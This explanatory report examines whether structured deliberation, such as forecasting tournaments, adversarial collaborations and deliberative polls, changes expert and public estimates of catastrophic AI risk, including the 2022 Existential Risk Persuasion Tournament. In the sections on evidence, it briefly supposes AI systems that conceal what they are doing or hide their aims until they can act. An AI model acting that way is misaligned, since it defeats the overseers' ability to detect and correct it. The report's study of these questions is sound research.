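# Does structured deliberation change expert and public beliefs about catastrophic AI risk?

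## What deliberation is and how belief change is measured

People who study advanced AI give very different probabilities that it will cause a catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports far lower figures from a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. That definition includes extinction, so the two views are further apart than the numbers suggest. Irving gives no end date, though he thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

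Loose terminology causes some of the confusion. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of people, with the threshold often set at 10%, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

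The gap is too large for clearer definitions to close. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have tried structured deliberation, in which people exchange arguments under set rules on who takes part, what they read, how they talk and when the organizers record their views. This might lead to convergence, where the gap between two camps narrows, or to entrenchment, where people hear the other side but hold their own view as firmly as before, or more firmly.

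### The formats

In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on precisely worded questions with fixed deadlines, and the organizers later score the answers against what happened. In tournaments on AI risk, participants also read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. Some participants are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Others are domain experts, who know about AI or another risk. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the institute's 2022 tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organizers asked separately about human extinction and about the death of at least 10% of people within a five-year period, each by several dates up to 2100.

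In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would settle their dispute, often with help from a neutral moderator. Much of the effort goes into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project run in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics, who put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI under 1%, and 11 concerned participants, who put it over 10%. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls.

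The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes its steps. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a list of policy proposals. They give the participants balanced reading, have them discuss the proposals in structured small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then they survey the same people again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

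A citizens' assembly also chooses its members by lottery, but they have to produce a text together. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes the method, describes a broadly representative group that spends significant time learning, deliberates with facilitators, looks for common ground and writes recommendations for policymakers. Recommendations that most members can support are a poor record of what each member believes. Even when the members agree almost unanimously, organizers can't tell whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed unless they also survey members individually.

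In a staged debate, speakers argue in front of an audience that votes before and after. The audience mostly listens, so this format involves the least deliberation of those listed, and it is also the cheapest. Some events are less structured than a debate. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

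### Four things that can change

Deliberation can change a participant's probability estimate, her confidence in it, the policies she favors, or her understanding of the opposing case. A participant who arrives thinking that AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe may leave with a different estimate. She may keep her estimate but become more confident in it, or less confident after finding out how much she had never considered. She may keep both her estimate and her confidence but come to favor a licensing law because someone showed her that it would cost little. Or all of these may stay the same, but she can now state the opposing case in terms its supporters would accept.

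A deliberation format can change a person's probability, their confidence in it, their policy preferences, or their understanding of the other side. Evidence that it changes one of these is not evidence that it changes another. This is clearest for policy preferences, which depend on costs, values and whether the policy would work, as well as on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want strict rules because they find a 1% chance of everyone dying intolerable, while someone at 30% may oppose a pause in AI development because they think rival countries would ignore it. Understanding can also improve without much change in probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in the 2023 collaboration largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but that the two groups had barely converged.

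Researchers therefore have to ask about each outcome separately. Kestin and Soares did this for three of the four, asking for a probability, confidence in it on a five-point scale, and agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Deliberative polls are usually narrower. The four American polls that Hewitt and colleagues use cover 65 proposals on matters such as voting rules, taxes, energy and the behavior of chatbots. These polls are good evidence on whether discussion changes what people want governments and companies to do, but they contain no evidence on whether it would bring Irving's 50% closer to the panel's 5%.

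### Measuring a change

The basic method is to survey people before and after the exchange, using identical wording. Wording matters more than usual when the subject is AI risk. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which they say may have raised the estimates. They also offered seven ranges instead of letting people enter their own number. The lowest range was "under 5%", so a listener whose estimate fell from 4% to 0.1% would have shown no change, and skeptics who disagreed with one another would all have given the same answer.

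A change in beliefs between two surveys does not show what caused it. Researchers also need a control group that answers the same surveys at the same times without going through the exchange. Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment in which 4,088 Americans talked with AI chatbots. A random three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest chatted about travel. Both groups answered the policy questions twice, so only the content of the conversation differed. Opinions spread further apart among those who discussed policy. Without the control group, this would have looked like a solid finding, but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant.

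Researchers have to distinguish the spread of opinions from other quantities, such as the average. If two camps of equal size start at 10% and 30% and both move to 20%, the average stays the same and the disagreement disappears. If both camps instead rise by ten points, the average rises too, but the gap between them is still 20 points. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure the average shift, the spread of all opinions, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans. For AI risk, the corresponding gap is between skeptics and concerned participants.

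Estimates of catastrophe are lopsided, so their mean and median can differ widely and change by different amounts. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median (the middle answer) is 1%. If the tenth person drops to 40%, the mean falls by five points and the median stays the same. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in answer to one question. The median can also exaggerate a change. At Harvard, the median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, while the mean rose by about six points. Readers given only one of these figures cannot infer the other.

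Then there is the choice of scale. Most people count in percentage points, and on that scale a skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has hardly stirred. Yet the skeptic now thinks catastrophe ten times as likely. Log odds capture this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number:

| Probability | Odds | Log odds (natural logarithm) |
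|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
| 77% | about 3.4 to 1 | +1.2 |

A skeptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% and a concerned participant who moves from 25% to 77% both rise by 2.3 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The first move is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 52, but under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, both are responses to equally strong evidence. The rule multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the catastrophe will happen than if it won't. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so two people who agree on the strength of a piece of evidence should move by the same amount in log-odds, wherever they began.

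Log odds have a weakness at very low probabilities, where skeptics' forecasts lie. Karger concedes that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A participant who writes 0.1% one day and 0.01% the next has also moved by 2.3 in log odds, perhaps without thinking of anything new. Percentage points are closer to what a policymaker needs when weighing expected harm. Reporting both measures is sensible, as is being wary of any claim of convergence that holds on only one of them.

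Finally, the timing of the survey matters. Opinions that shift during a lecture may drift back within weeks, so researchers need to survey participants again some months later to learn whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience right after the event and describe neither a later survey nor a control group, so their result is best read as an immediate reaction.

### How a study can mislead

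News is the most obvious hazard, since AI moves quickly and deliberation takes weeks. Panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated, among other things, when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not settle the question, because the models had already been released. Still, if the panelists had spent that week in discussion and then answered again, the news might well have changed some of their estimates, and researchers could easily have credited the discussion. A control group that answers on the same dates deals with this problem, because its members read the same news.

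Regression to the mean is harder to see. Any answer to a question like "what is the chance that AI ends humanity?" is part settled view and part noise. Suppose a man's settled view is about 10%, but he says 5% on some days and 25% on others. A recruiter who wants people above 20% will select him only on a high day. If he is asked again a month later, he will probably say something nearer to 10%, whether or not anyone has argued with him. The reverse happens among people selected for very low answers. The high group's answers fall and the low group's rise, so discussion seems to have brought the groups closer to agreement. To guard against this, researchers can survey people twice before the exchange and use the second answer as the starting point, or select a control group by the same rule and have it skip the exchange.

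Adversarial collaborations are vulnerable to regression to the mean because they recruit people who disagree strongly. The 2023 project was probably less vulnerable than most, since it recruited its concerned participants by referral, largely because of who they were rather than because of one unrepresentative answer. Regression to the mean makes views appear to converge, so it cannot explain why a study found very little convergence.

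Dropout and self-selection affect who answers a survey. About 180 people came to the Harvard event. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 could be matched as having done both. If unconvinced people had left early, comparing all the answers from before with all the answers from after would have made their departure look like persuasion. Matching individuals removes that error, though the 89 may still differ from the other half of the attendees. They certainly differed from the public, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke. Their response to an argument is weak evidence of how a random sample would respond.

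People also tend to give the answer they think is wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an audience that has just heard a case for alarm may feel pressure to report a higher figure when asked the same questions again. Their polling was anonymous, which reduces that pressure. In a project whose stated purpose is to reduce disagreement, participants may instead feel pressure to make small concessions to the other side, because moving a little looks open-minded.

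### Why agreement is not accuracy

These measures show whether beliefs moved, but not whether they became more accurate, and no direct test of accuracy is available for forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on expert prediction underlies most modern forecasting tournaments, held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone dies. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could score them, but long after the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform. Even then, they would have only one result. If no catastrophe occurs by 2100, a person who said 2% and a person who said 20% could both claim to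 have been reasonable, and it would take many comparable centuries to tell which forecast was more accurate.

Forecasters can be scored on questions about the nearer future. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI capabilities with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. A good forecasting record in geopolitics may therefore not carry over to AI. The result doesn't show that experts are also more accurate about catastrophe, since a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do. Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can observe and might learn from about larger ones. How much they can learn depends on whether the causes are the same. A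 run of power grid accidents would help people estimate the risk from an AI that breaks infrastructure by mistake, but would help much less with the risk from one that hides its aims until it can act on them.

Unless forecasts can be scored for accuracy, convergence doesn't show whether deliberation improved them. Suppose the best estimate of the risk from all the evidence were 20%, and skeptics at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25% talked until both said 3%. The skeptics would be closer to the best estimate, but the concerned group would have gone from nearly right to badly wrong. Continued disagreement is also ambiguous, because one group may have been right not to move.

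## What theory predicts when people who disagree exchange arguments

In an influential paper, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that under strict assumptions, two reasonable people who know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing. Skeptics and concerned participants do keep disagreeing about AI, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for them. Which assumption fails determines what deliberation could achieve.

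### Aumann's agreement theorem

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that two people have a common prior, meaning they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. The second is that their estimates are common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. If both assumptions hold, the estimates must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence and never share it.

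Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people think every possible weighting of the coin is equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had tossed the coin several times without knowing how many times the other had, one exchange might not be enough, but further rounds would bring them to the same number.

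The proof starts with the set P of all situations consistent with what two people, Ann and Ben, have as common knowledge. Ann's private information divides P into smaller groups of situations, and she knows which group she is in. If it is common knowledge that she estimates the probability of an event at 30%, her estimate must be 30% in every group, because P would exclude any group where it was different. The probability of the event across all of P is a weighted average of her estimates in the groups, so it is also 30%. Ben's information divides P differently, but by the same argument his estimate equals the probability across P. With a common prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their estimates must be equal.

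Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann describes four equally likely situations, W, X, Y and Z, and an event that happens only in W and Z. The real situation is W. Ann knows only that it is W or X, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Ben knows only that it isn't Z, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet the two differ. However, Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his probability, because he can't rule out Y, and in Y she would not know whether it was 1/3 or 1.

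Now suppose they announce their numbers. When Ben says 1/3, both know that it isn't Z. If it were Y, Ann would then have dropped to zero. She stays at 1/2, so Ben learns that it isn't Y and moves to 1/2 as well. He learned this from her keeping her number after hearing his, not from the number itself. This is a reason to have forecasters respond to one another over several rounds instead of sending them a table of everyone's estimates.

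Lack of time is a poor explanation for the small amount of convergence in the 2023 collaboration. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the number of messages two people need depends on how closely they want to agree and how sure they want to be of getting there, not on how much they know. About a thousand bits, roughly the size of one typed sentence in a text file, are enough for a 90% chance of agreeing within ten percentage points. Ten points is a loose standard for AI risk, since 0.1% and 9% would count as agreement, but eight weeks of discussion should have been ample to meet it. The same chance of agreeing within a tenth of a point is guaranteed only after about ten million messages.

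The theorem also implies that if two people share a prior and trust each other, each should expect the other's next estimate to average the estimate they just gave. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next answer to average 90%. He may know something that takes him above or below that, but she can't predict which. Likewise, a concerned participant who has just said 25% should expect a skeptic's next figure to average 25%, though few people who have watched such a discussion would expect that.

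### Why real groups fail the assumptions

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed what happens when theorists weaken the assumptions one at a time. Most of the assumptions matter little. People don't have to be certain that the other person is honest or heard them correctly, because small doubts allow only small differences of opinion. They don't have to be perfect calculators either. The exception is the common prior, because people who start from different priors can disagree forever, however much evidence they share.

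People could easily have different priors about AI. One person might start from the long record of new technologies that did not wipe out humanity, and another from the thought that more capable agents usually get their way over less capable ones. With so little direct evidence, these starting points account for much of the final estimate. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational people can differ only because they have had different information. Aaronson extends the argument by asking what made the priors differ. If the answer is a teacher or a career, that is just more information, and the two people must have had the same prior before it. Once all such influences are counted as information, the difference would have to be in their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion because of their genes. Aumann was less sure, and thought that lasting disagreement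 among people who respect each other might count against common priors, though they might instead suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

Cowen and Hanson think this suspicion explains most disagreement and is usually unfair. They call a disagreement dishonest when it persists mainly because people break the standards of rationality they hold others to. People criticize others for overrating their own judgment, then overrate their own. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Most of this is self-deception, not lying. A skeptic of AI risk may attribute the other side's estimates to their social circle, while a concerned participant may attribute the skeptic's to ignorance of the technology. Each needs some reason to think their own camp is free of similar faults.

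Cowen and Hanson's account of disagreement is plausible in general, though it rests on what they call "stylized facts", some of which they accept may be wrong. It is less convincing as a charge of dishonesty against people who disagree about AI. A belief about how often new technologies cause disasters doesn't flatter anyone, and they allow that people can honestly differ over priors that are not self-serving, so persistent disagreement about AI is weak evidence of bad faith.

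The more recent results in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) do not require perfect reasoners with a shared, known prior, but they hold only over long series of conversations. Forecasters who discuss hundreds of short-run questions might meet that condition, but two people arguing about whether AI will end humanity do not, because they have only one question.

### Two people who accept the same evidence

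The skeptic at 0.1% and the concerned participant at 25% might have different priors but otherwise reason perfectly. If both accept evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, they move to about 1% and 77%, which is the same change in log odds for each.

The gap between them has tripled, from 25 percentage points to 76. On a chart of percentages this would look like severe polarization, yet neither person made a mistake. If they go on to accept more evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the rest, the gap in points grows further and then shrinks:

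| Pieces of evidence accepted | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

Reassuring evidence has the opposite effect. If both accept evidence that is ten times more likely when no catastrophe is coming, the skeptic drops to 0.01% and the concerned participant to about 3%. The gap falls from 25 points to 3, even though the two remain just as far apart in log odds. Convergence in percentage points may therefore show only that the participants heard reassuring evidence.

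All this assumes that the two people agree on how strong the evidence is, which they may not. Suppose a test catches an AI system concealing what it is doing. A skeptic who believes that developers catch nearly all such behavior sees a safeguard that works and becomes less worried. A concerned participant who believes that they catch very little infers that there are many more undetected cases and becomes more worried. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that some cases of this kind are consistent with rational revision of beliefs. A mixed group would do better to argue about the detection rate than about what the test result means for extinction, because the detection rate is the crux of the disagreement and is much easier to study.

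### How far anyone can expect to move

A coherent person also cannot expect a discussion to raise or lower her probability on average. Her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected that average to be higher, she should already have raised her estimate.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or more, because the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, has to be 0.1%. If the chance were higher than 10%, the futures in which she holds at least 1% would push the average above 0.1% by themselves, since the other futures can't contribute less than zero. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 puts the same limit on the chance that her estimate will ever go above 1%, even if it comes back down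 afterwards. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) states the inequality in its general form.

The evidence in the earlier example fits this limit closely. Suppose the evidence is certain to appear if catastrophe is coming and has a one in ten chance of appearing otherwise. The skeptic then gives it about a 10% chance of appearing, and the concerned participant about 33%. They disagree about whether the evidence will appear as well as whether catastrophe will happen, so they can forecast the evidence and check their forecasts.

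The limit is much tighter for skeptics than for concerned participants. A skeptic at 0.1% can coherently give at most a 0.4% chance to ever reaching 25%. Someone at 25% can give up to a 76% chance to falling to 1%, because her probability of no catastrophe need only rise from 75% to 99%. Only the concerned participant, then, can coherently expect to end up near the other's estimate.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, used this to challenge people with very low estimates. If they expect to become worried when they see more capable systems, and expect such systems to arrive, they should be more worried already. He also challenged people who are almost certain of doom and leave little room for becoming more hopeful later, for the same reason.

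The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. A tenth of waterfalls are deadly, so the passengers start with an 8% chance of dying. There is an 80% chance that they will pass no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero. Expecting a rise is coherent because the weighted average of these two estimates is still 8%. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive and to turn out safe is in a similar position, and may reasonably expect to worry somewhat more before worrying less.

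Despite this limit, a large change in belief can be reasonable. Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk in 2021 and soon more than doubled it, though he should have thought such a large increase had less than an even chance of happening. He allows that the first number may have been wrong, in which case correcting it was better than defending it. Many people have never thought through what an estimate like 0.1% implies. If most of the skeptics in a study raised their estimates tenfold, they might have encountered something surprising, or they might have been thinking seriously about the question for the first time. Their increases also wouldn't count as separate surprises, since they all heard the same arguments.

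Even practiced forecasters break these rules. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, tested the estimates of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events. They summed the squared changes in each forecaster's probability estimate, *p*. On average, this total should equal the fall in the forecaster's uncertainty, measured as *p*(1−*p*). The actual total was 20% higher. Some of the movement after any discussion is therefore likely to be overreaction, so a large shift isn't reliable evidence that people learned a lot.

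### Biased assimilation and backfire

Psychologists have mostly asked instead whether people judge unwelcome evidence fairly. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment, which used 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment picked from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to them. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. The tendency to judge evidence as better when it agrees with one's own view is called biased assimilation.

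Students who supported the death penalty also said the exercise had made them more favorable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said it had made them less favorable, by 1.7. The same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two sides' views further apart.

The finding about ratings has held up well. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for flaws in them and judge them weaker as a result. The finding about polarization has not held up well. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that people seldom actually moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one. The original experiment had relied on students' own accounts of how their views had changed, and it had no control group.

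Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original experiment online with 118 people and got the same result when they analyzed the answers in the original way. They also randomly assigned other participants to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Among these participants, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read, so people can learn from a study even when they think poorly of it.

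Backfire is the stronger claim that a correction makes people believe the mistaken idea more firmly. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to say that it had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues where backfire seemed most likely and found it on none of them. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in any of their three experiments.

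In a mixed group discussing AI, skeptics and concerned participants should therefore rate the same reading list very differently, and each camp should conclude that the other has the weaker case. But hearing the concerned case should not make skeptics more skeptical. If the evidence favors one side, both camps should move toward it, though perhaps by less than the evidence warrants, and people who are entrenched should mostly just keep their existing views. The main doubt is how far these experiments carry over to AI. Participants spent minutes reading about topics on which they had no professional reputation, and many of the corrections concerned facts that anyone could look up. Someone who has argued in public for years that AI is or isn't a grave danger has more to lose by changing their mind.

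If backfire did occur predictably, it would also be hard to reconcile with coherent beliefs. A skeptic who knows that a workshop will leave her more skeptical on average should lower her estimate of the risk before she goes. The philosopher Kevin Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions make any predictable polarization irrational. He rejects those assumptions because he thinks that people who can foresee how their views will shift are sometimes reasoning well.

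### Who people argue with

In many of these experiments, people read alone. Group discussion adds another influence, the mix of opinions in the room. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they already disliked. Afterwards they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. This is group polarization, which the psychologists Myers and Twenge, in *Social Psychology*, describe as what happens when talk among like-minded people amplifies their existing attitudes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called it a law in a 1999 paper, gave two main explanations. When a group leans one way, the new arguments its members hear mostly favor that side. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they shift their views toward the group's. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal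 Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs meet in separate groups to discuss issues such as climate change. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers.

Cowen and Hanson cite Sunstein for the claim that people's views often move further apart after a long dialogue. The experiments support a narrower claim, that groups whose members already agree become more extreme. When Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein formed groups split equally between two opposing sides in the 1970s, the sides moved toward each other, though they moved least on familiar public controversies.

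A balanced panel of skeptics and concerned participants should therefore converge somewhat, and newcomers to the subject should move more than veterans. The risk is that participants in a mixed project may still do most of their talking in like-minded groups between sessions, for example if each camp has its own chat channel or returns every evening to colleagues who share its view. Organizers can easily miss this if they record only the joint meetings.

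The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more hopeful about argument between opponents. In 2011 they proposed that human reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to judge whether to be persuaded by them. On this view, people on their own are good at finding support for what they already think and poor at finding fault with it, but they are much more critical of other people's reasons. In an experiment by Mercier and colleagues, participants saw their own earlier arguments presented as someone else's, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected them. The theory therefore predicts that a person thinking alone is likely to become entrenched, while in a group that disagrees, each side can supply criticism that the other is unlikely to produce.

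The best evidence for this comes from logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. About one in ten gets it right alone, and roughly three quarters do after discussing it in small groups. Often one member sees the answer and can show the others why it is right. No one can do that for the probability of an existential catastrophe, so a group that disagrees about AI risk shouldn't expect its final estimates to improve as much. It should do better on smaller questions that an argument can settle, such as whether an experiment measured what the researchers thought it did, or whether a step in an argument for catastrophe follows. If Mercier and Sperber are right, participants should leave with fewer bad arguments for their own side, even when their probability estimates have hardly changed.

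## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast the chance of human extinction and then tried to change one another's minds. The participants wrote millions of words and could win money by being persuasive. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) nevertheless reported "minimal convergence of beliefs", and the largest disagreement was about AI.

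### How the tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of existential risks, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that people often cited Ord's figures, but that he could find no systematic survey of what large numbers of experts and proven forecasters thought.

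The organizers spent about six months on definitions. They defined an AI-caused catastrophe as AI killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI-caused extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the population below 5,000. A future in which AI systems took permanent control but left more than 90% of people alive would count as neither, so the forecasts don't cover every kind of existential catastrophe.

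The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each merged team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI spending.

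This order risked group polarization, since time with their own group may have hardened people's views before they met the other side. One participant later wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

Participants could earn money for both persuasion and accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. For the shorter-run questions, the organizers put money in escrow to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Such payments don't work for questions about 2100, because few people will try harder today for $10 they might collect in 78 years.

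### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For the long-run questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organizers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median answer. The organizers can score a prediction as soon as the other group has answered, without waiting to see whether the event happens.

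People rewarded for matching each other's forecasts could settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, nobody gains by working harder, because a different answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, their best choice is to do it too. The method therefore relies on forecasters with strong records.

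Honesty is harder to secure than effort. In a simple version of their model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. Her best answer is then a weighted average:

(α × her own estimate + π × her guess at the others' average) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks that everyone's evidence is unbiased, her own estimate is also her best guess at the others' average, so she reports what she believes. That assumption is doubtful for AI risk, because neither side of the dispute expects the other to be roughly right. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% and expects the superforecasters to say 1%. If her own estimate and theirs have equal weight, she should answer 10.5%, and if the prize for matching them is large enough, she should answer close to 1%. The payment therefore encourages honesty only among people who trust each other's estimates.

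The tournament's organizers avoided this problem by asking participants for their own estimate and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants could earn a reward only for the two predictions, and the published figures are mainly their own estimates. They therefore had a financial incentive to understand the other side, but not to get their own probability of extinction right.

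The evidence that reciprocal scoring improves accuracy comes from an online experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win bonuses for forecasts close to the actual outcome, and a second, the reciprocal scoring group, for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery that didn't depend on accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group, in standard deviations of the control group's scores. On a secondary measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding people for the actual outcome.

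This is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting a more skilled group than their own, which gave them a stronger reason to seek the truth than predicting people like themselves would have. The method may also discourage experts from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues anticipated this and recommended large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with finding an obscure article, but probably much less with judgment that takes years of work on AI systems to acquire.

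In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise treating scores for predicting others' views "warily, as imperfect proxies". Tournament participants with the best such scores gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), but this doesn't show that better judges were less worried. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a low estimate would have predicted something close to the superforecasters' median without any special insight.

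### What the two groups believed

These were the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts on each subject, and those for all causes come from all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
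| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

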